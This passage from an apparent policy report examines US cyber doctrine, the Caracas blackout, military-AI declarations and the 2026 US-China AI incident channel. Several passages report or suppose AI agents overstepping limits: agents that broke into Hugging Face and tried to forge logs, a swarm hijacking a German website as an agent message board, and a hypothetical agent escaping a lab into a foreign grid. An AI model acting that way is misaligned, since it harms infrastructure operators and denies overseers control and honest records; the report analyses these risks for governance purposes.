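The military's publicly described plans are more cautious. By October 2026, a task force at Army Cyber Command had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a type of unit that defends networks, made up of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian cyber official, told a conference in June that a new Pentagon strategy would give "a very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force. In *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that officials' previews of the strategy emphasised offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

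### American code in Russia's power grid

In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid. Its sources, current and former officials, described the operation as a warning to Vladimir Putin and a way to be ready if a major conflict broke out. American probes of the grid went back to at least 2012, but the new intrusions went deeper and relied on the authorities that Trump and Congress had granted in 2018. Trump called the story false and "a virtual act of treason", although officials at his National Security Council had told the newspaper that they had no security concerns about the story's details.

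That reaction makes more sense if Washington wanted Moscow to know about the access than if the access was supposed to stay secret. The report has never been officially confirmed, and nobody has shown publicly that the code could have cut off power. If the report was accurate, the United States did to Russia roughly what it accuses China of doing in Littleton. An American official could explain the operation as a response to Russia's earlier break-ins at American energy companies, but norm 13(f) has no exception for retaliation. The operation could comply with the norm only on the literal reading that would also clear Volt Typhoon.

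### The Caracas power cut

On 3 January 2026, US forces entered Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of Caracas lost power during the raid. Trump said afterwards that the lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the troops. Many news outlets reported a cyberattack on the grid, based on the two remarks together.

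Some evidence fits that account. The lights went off at once, without the flicker of an ordinary failure, and several substations had power again within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that bombed equipment would not have come back so fast (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). In the same article, former White House cyber official J. Michael Daniel cautioned that spies or local accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

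The physical evidence suggests that a conventional attack caused the outages. Photographs and videos show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil at Caracas substations, and the Venezuelan government blamed missiles. Experts who examined the material for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* found that the damage at three substations could explain the outages by itself. Patrick Miller, who runs a security firm, asked why anyone who was going to shoot up the substations would need a cyberattack as well. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, suggested that hackers might have cut the power briefly before the missiles arrived, which would fit both sets of evidence.

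Cyber Command said only that it was "proud to support" the operation. In April its commander, Rudd (2026), told the Senate that cyber operations had played a part in military action in South America, but he did not mention the grid. In its March strategy, the White House credited the raid with leaving adversaries "blind and uncomprehending". Officials have acknowledged that Cyber Command took part, but neither it nor the Pentagon has publicly confirmed that a cyberattack cut the power. In *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a London defence institute, judges that the United States "almost certainly" had access to Venezuelan networks beforehand for intelligence. Whether it used that access to cause damage is unknown.

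Whatever the hackers did in Caracas falls under the half of the 2018 strategy in which cyber forces fight alongside the army, navy and air force. It was not defending forward, because Venezuela's grid was not the source of an attack on American networks. The use of cyber forces in joint combat seems to be growing. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) quotes Sutton describing a move away from "cyber-on-cyber" work towards cyber as an integrated tool of warfare. Commanders now request more of these operations than the military can supply.

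### Whether war or secrecy gets around the norm

If American hackers did cut the power, the obvious defence is that the norm applies only in peacetime and the raid was a military operation. One of the damaged substations was at the Fuerte Tiuna military base, which would strengthen the claim that that substation was a lawful target.

The defence has two weaknesses. The White House describes the operation as bringing a "narco-terrorist" to justice, which sounds like an arrest, and a government can't easily claim the wider latitude allowed in war for an arrest. The more serious weakness is that the norm depends on international law, which includes the UN Charter's ban on force. If the raid was unlawful, a cyberattack that helped it succeed was probably unlawful too, even if the raid started an armed conflict.

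Secrecy doesn't help the United States legally either, because the 2018 statute determines which American officials must approve and be told about a clandestine operation, not what the country owes Venezuela or Russia. In practice, secrecy helps a great deal, because other governments cannot hold a state to a norm when they can't show what it did. Seven years after the report about Russia's grid and almost a year after Caracas, outsiders still cannot say whether the United States broke 13(f) in either case.

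### Tacit limits or imitation

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett offer the best-developed defence of the doctrine in their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) and earlier papers. They argue that states connected to the same networks are always in contact, so threatening to punish a future attack does little to stop small, everyday operations. In their account, rivals learn the limits by acting and watching how others respond, and they keep their operations below the level of an armed attack because none of them wants a war. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this "agreed competition", although the agreement is tacit. Cyber Command consulted Harknett on its 2018 vision, so he is partly defending his own advice.

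Decent evidence indicates that cyber operations seldom lead to war. The Pentagon has carried out many since 2018, and none is publicly known to have set off an armed conflict. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off a strike and reportedly had Cyber Command attack Iranian intelligence systems instead, which suggests that a cyberattack can sometimes replace a military strike. In a survey experiment published the same year, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects.

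Critics worry that if the United States treats constant intrusion as normal, China and Russia could do the same and cite the American example. In The Cipher Brief in 2018, one critic accepted that Cyber Command had to contest its adversaries more actively, but objected that the vision ignored many of the risks, including those of operating in friendly countries' networks. Other critics called "defend forward" a euphemism for offence.

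The timing of Volt Typhoon gives this argument some support. The group had been inside some American networks since at least early 2019, within about a year of Cyber Command's vision. But Russia cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, before the United States announced either doctrine, and China had its own reasons to prepare for a war over Taiwan, so imitation is possible but unproven. Persistent engagement also does not seem to have made rivals pull back, since Volt Typhoon was still building new networks in 2026.

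Even if the tacit limits are real, they may do little to protect a water utility. If the shared limit is armed attack, pre-positioning falls below it, and every large state can keep hidden access to the others' power grids until a war begins. AI agents could weaken even that limit, because tacit bargaining requires each side to recognise the other's restraint, and an agent that goes further than its operators intended sends a signal they did not choose. The more immediate problem is Caracas. If China cut off Taipei's power in the first hour of an invasion, it could answer US complaints by quoting Trump's boast about his "certain expertise".

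## US statements and talks on military AI, nuclear control and AI incidents

American officials wrote the UN norms and the Pentagon's cyber doctrine before AI could carry out much of an attack by itself. Since 2023 Washington has also addressed AI directly in a declaration on its military use, a sentence agreed with China about nuclear weapons, and an arrangement with China for AI incidents. None is legally binding, and none mentions power grids or water systems. They could still limit an AI-enabled attack on such systems, depending on what they require of the attacker.

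### The 2023 declaration on military AI

The State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. After consulting other governments, the Biden administration issued a revised text that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

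The revised text contains ten measures. Under them, endorsing states should review new AI capabilities for compliance with international law, test them throughout their working life, and have senior officials oversee the high-consequence ones. They should also give each system a well-defined use, train its operators not to trust it blindly, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

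The declaration contains no provision on cyber operations, but its definitions cover much more than weapons. The natural reading is that an AI agent used by Cyber Command to break into a foreign network would count as a military AI capability, while an identical agent used by a civilian intelligence service would not.

The declaration covers how carefully a military uses AI. It leaves the choice of target to existing law, which it calls on states to obey but does not extend. For example, the armed forces of an endorsing state could build an agent to shut down a foreign power station. If lawyers reviewed it, engineers tested it, a general supervised it and the operators knew its limits, the state would have done nearly everything the declaration calls for, and the attack could go ahead.

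The declaration's requirement for an off switch is its only measure that might limit AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. An agent that lies dormant in a water utility and decides for itself when war has begun may have no reliable connection through which its owners could deactivate it, since regular contact would help defenders find it. A government that took the declaration seriously would have trouble justifying such an agent, although nobody outside that government could check whether it complied.

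### The missing sentence on nuclear weapons

The February 2023 text also included a commitment that states should keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November text omitted this commitment.

The United States had not changed its own policy. It had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, in a paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration may have made the cut to get as many endorsements as possible. Most of the states it was courting have no nuclear weapons, and some of them dislike any document that treats nuclear use as something to manage well. The cut was still a loss, because the word "informing" extends the promise to early-warning systems and the data they give a president.

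### Washington steps back from its own project

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration, but it has done little to promote it. Its behaviour elsewhere suggests that it has lost interest in such agreements. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third in the series of military-AI summits that began in The Hague. Only 35 of the 85 present signed the closing statement, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, training and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign. The United States is very unlikely to have declined because of the content, since much of the statement resembled what the United States had written three years earlier, and it had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit in Seoul.

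American votes at the United Nations have moved in the same direction. In 2023 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it voted against a successor resolution in the disarmament committee. The only other votes against came from Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, while 156 states voted in favour.

That autumn the United States also opposed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, which asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. Russia voted no as well. Opposing the resolution doesn't mean supporting missile launches by machines, and Washington can say that it already has a policy of human control. But the administration passed up an easy opportunity to repeat that policy publicly.

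### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. They did not sign a document. China's account of the meeting also included the nuclear statement, which gives it more weight than if only the White House had reported it.

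The two governments took about a year to agree on the sentence about nuclear weapons. When their presidents met in California in November 2023, they agreed to start government talks on AI but did not make the nuclear pledge that the press had expected. The one formal round of those talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Given these difficulties, any agreed sentence on nuclear weapons was an achievement, but it was an easy commitment to make because neither government was known to be planning to let a computer make a launch decision.

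The sentence covers only the decision itself, not the steps before it. An AI agent could, for example, break into an early-warning network and make a few harmless satellite launches look like incoming missiles. If a president with ten minutes to decide then ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision and both sides would have kept their word. Under the February 2023 wording, there would at least have been a question about who controlled the information, although that wording also addressed a state's use of AI in its own systems, not attacks on someone else's.

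An explicit promise to leave each other's nuclear command systems alone would have been far more useful here, but also much harder to negotiate. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that nuclear and conventional forces increasingly depend on the same satellites and communications, a problem he calls entanglement. An intruder who only wants to disrupt conventional operations could therefore look like one preparing a nuclear first strike. Both militaries would want to keep the option of attacking those shared systems in a conventional war, and neither could easily prove that it had stayed out of them.

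US nuclear policy makes the omission more serious. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said that it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear command and warning systems. The review did not say that a cyberattack would qualify, and few would meet that high standard. Still, an AI agent that moved from a telecommunications company's network into a military warning network would be getting closer to the systems that the US has most explicitly threatened to defend with nuclear weapons.

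Trump has not publicly restated the Lima sentence with Xi. A senior official told Politico in 2025 that the administration supported human control of nuclear weapons, which suggests the policy survives. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where they agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration does not appear to mention AI in nuclear command, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

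### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The 2026 talks with China come closest to addressing AI-enabled attacks. The two countries agreed to hold them at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May. Chinese academics at Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The introduction to DigiChina's Stanford forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

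*What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites press reports, based on anonymous sources, that by early September the United States had made AI-directed cyberattacks its top priority, while China wanted to reopen the question of chip export controls. One anonymous source told Reuters that Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese AI labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, according to a report carried by The Jerusalem Post (*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*).

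Anthropic could describe the GTG-1002 campaign because the attackers were using its model, and a lab in that position may see an attack before any of the victims do. If it warned other labs, they could look for the same operators among their own users. This might work quite well against a criminal gang that moves from one model to another.

The proposal looks much weaker against attacks by a state. A Chinese lab that noticed its government's hackers preparing an attack on an American utility would have to report them to a foreign competitor. An American lab would have to worry that the attackers would learn from its warning how it had caught them. Labs also can't police a model that anyone can download and run privately. The two sides also have very little trust in each other. In June, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying an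 Anthropic model. The published September agreement contains no role for the labs, so the proposal either failed or was taken up less publicly.

A White House official had denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September, but AI came up in the trade negotiations instead. On 20 September, officials meeting in New York discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, as CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The people discussing runaway AI agents were also negotiating tariffs, which may have made a deal quicker but also makes it easier for either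 side to suspend the talks in a trade dispute.

### The September agreement

After Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI". The two countries also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the White House fact sheet with the Chinese government's version, which matches it closely. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese version still calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government promised it "in November".

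The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would have set at least a rough threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had explained what kind of notice each side would give. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They announced it separately from the AI channel. It is unclear which of the two channels they would use if an AI agent attacked a power company that also supplied a naval base.

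Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, pointed to the same gaps. It wrote that time had been short and that the two sides had left concrete questions for November. Its list of those questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is more precise than anything either government has published. The account called for the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

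### Did the November dialogue take place?

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

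Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. These remarks come from a Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, which mentions an action plan for the overall relationship but no result on AI. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he feared losing the American lead.

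None of this was a round of the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and neither government seems to have announced since that it took place. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, but as of early December 2026 there is no published definition of an incident, no reporting deadline and no sign that the channel is operating. Trump and Xi have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the summit as their next expected meeting.

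### What an alert can do without a threshold

In the earlier example, an agent escapes from an American laboratory into a Chinese grid operator's network. For an alert to help, the laboratory has to notice the escape, tell the US government, and persuade an official that it is serious enough to pass on. Someone in Beijing then has to answer and get the message to the operator's engineers while it is still useful.

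If all that works, Washington could use the alert to send the addresses the agent is using, the flaw it came in through and instructions for cutting it off. Chinese engineers could check those details against their own logs within minutes, which would give them a way to stop the agent and some evidence of good faith. A bare statement that it was an accident would be much less useful. Washington's own knowledge may also be incomplete, because an agent may try to forge the logs, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

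Without a threshold for reporting AI incidents, silence is hard to interpret. If Beijing finds an American AI agent in its grid and has received no warning, Washington may have missed it, judged it too minor to report, or sent it. A clear rule would make silence more informative, because failing to report would be a breach. Officials without a rule are also likely to report too little, because every alert reveals something to a rival about what the sender's models can do and exposes an American company to embarrassment or more serious harm.

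A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model for the channel than the "red telephone" to which people have compared it. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. An AI version would require a government to tell the other side when an AI agent from its territory entered critical infrastructure abroad, and to shut the agent down. Nothing published since September includes such requirements.

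The United States has had more modest results with a cyber hotline. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a channel set up with Russia three years earlier to warn Moscow against interfering with the US election. The message was delivered, but Russia had no obligation to act on it, and the channel gave Washington no new way to compel Russia to do so.

China has also declined American calls, as when its defence minister would not speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A channel that each side may ignore is most useful when both already want to calm things down. Both probably would if a runaway AI agent caused a blackout by accident, since neither government would gain from it. The channel is less suited to a case like Volt Typhoon, because no government will use an alert line to disclose access that it is saving for a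 war. The September agreement does not call for either government to give up such access.

### Talks with Beijing and hostility to global rules

The administration is willing to discuss these risks with China but opposes almost any attempt to discuss them through an international body. At a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which can write reports but has no regulatory power. The United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the appointment.

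Within days of the agreement with Xi, Kratsios repeated the point, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan quotes him rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and treats the talks with Washington as one part of that effort.

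The US preference for talks with one rival is broadly consistent with its preference for voluntary norms over a cyber treaty, since both leave Washington free to stop at any time. There is also a good practical argument for such talks, because the two countries have most of the leading labs and two governments can agree on a phone line faster than 193. But an AI agent on the internet can affect other countries too. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in spring 2026 and turned it into a message board for other agents. The September agreement would not have given Germany a right to a warning.
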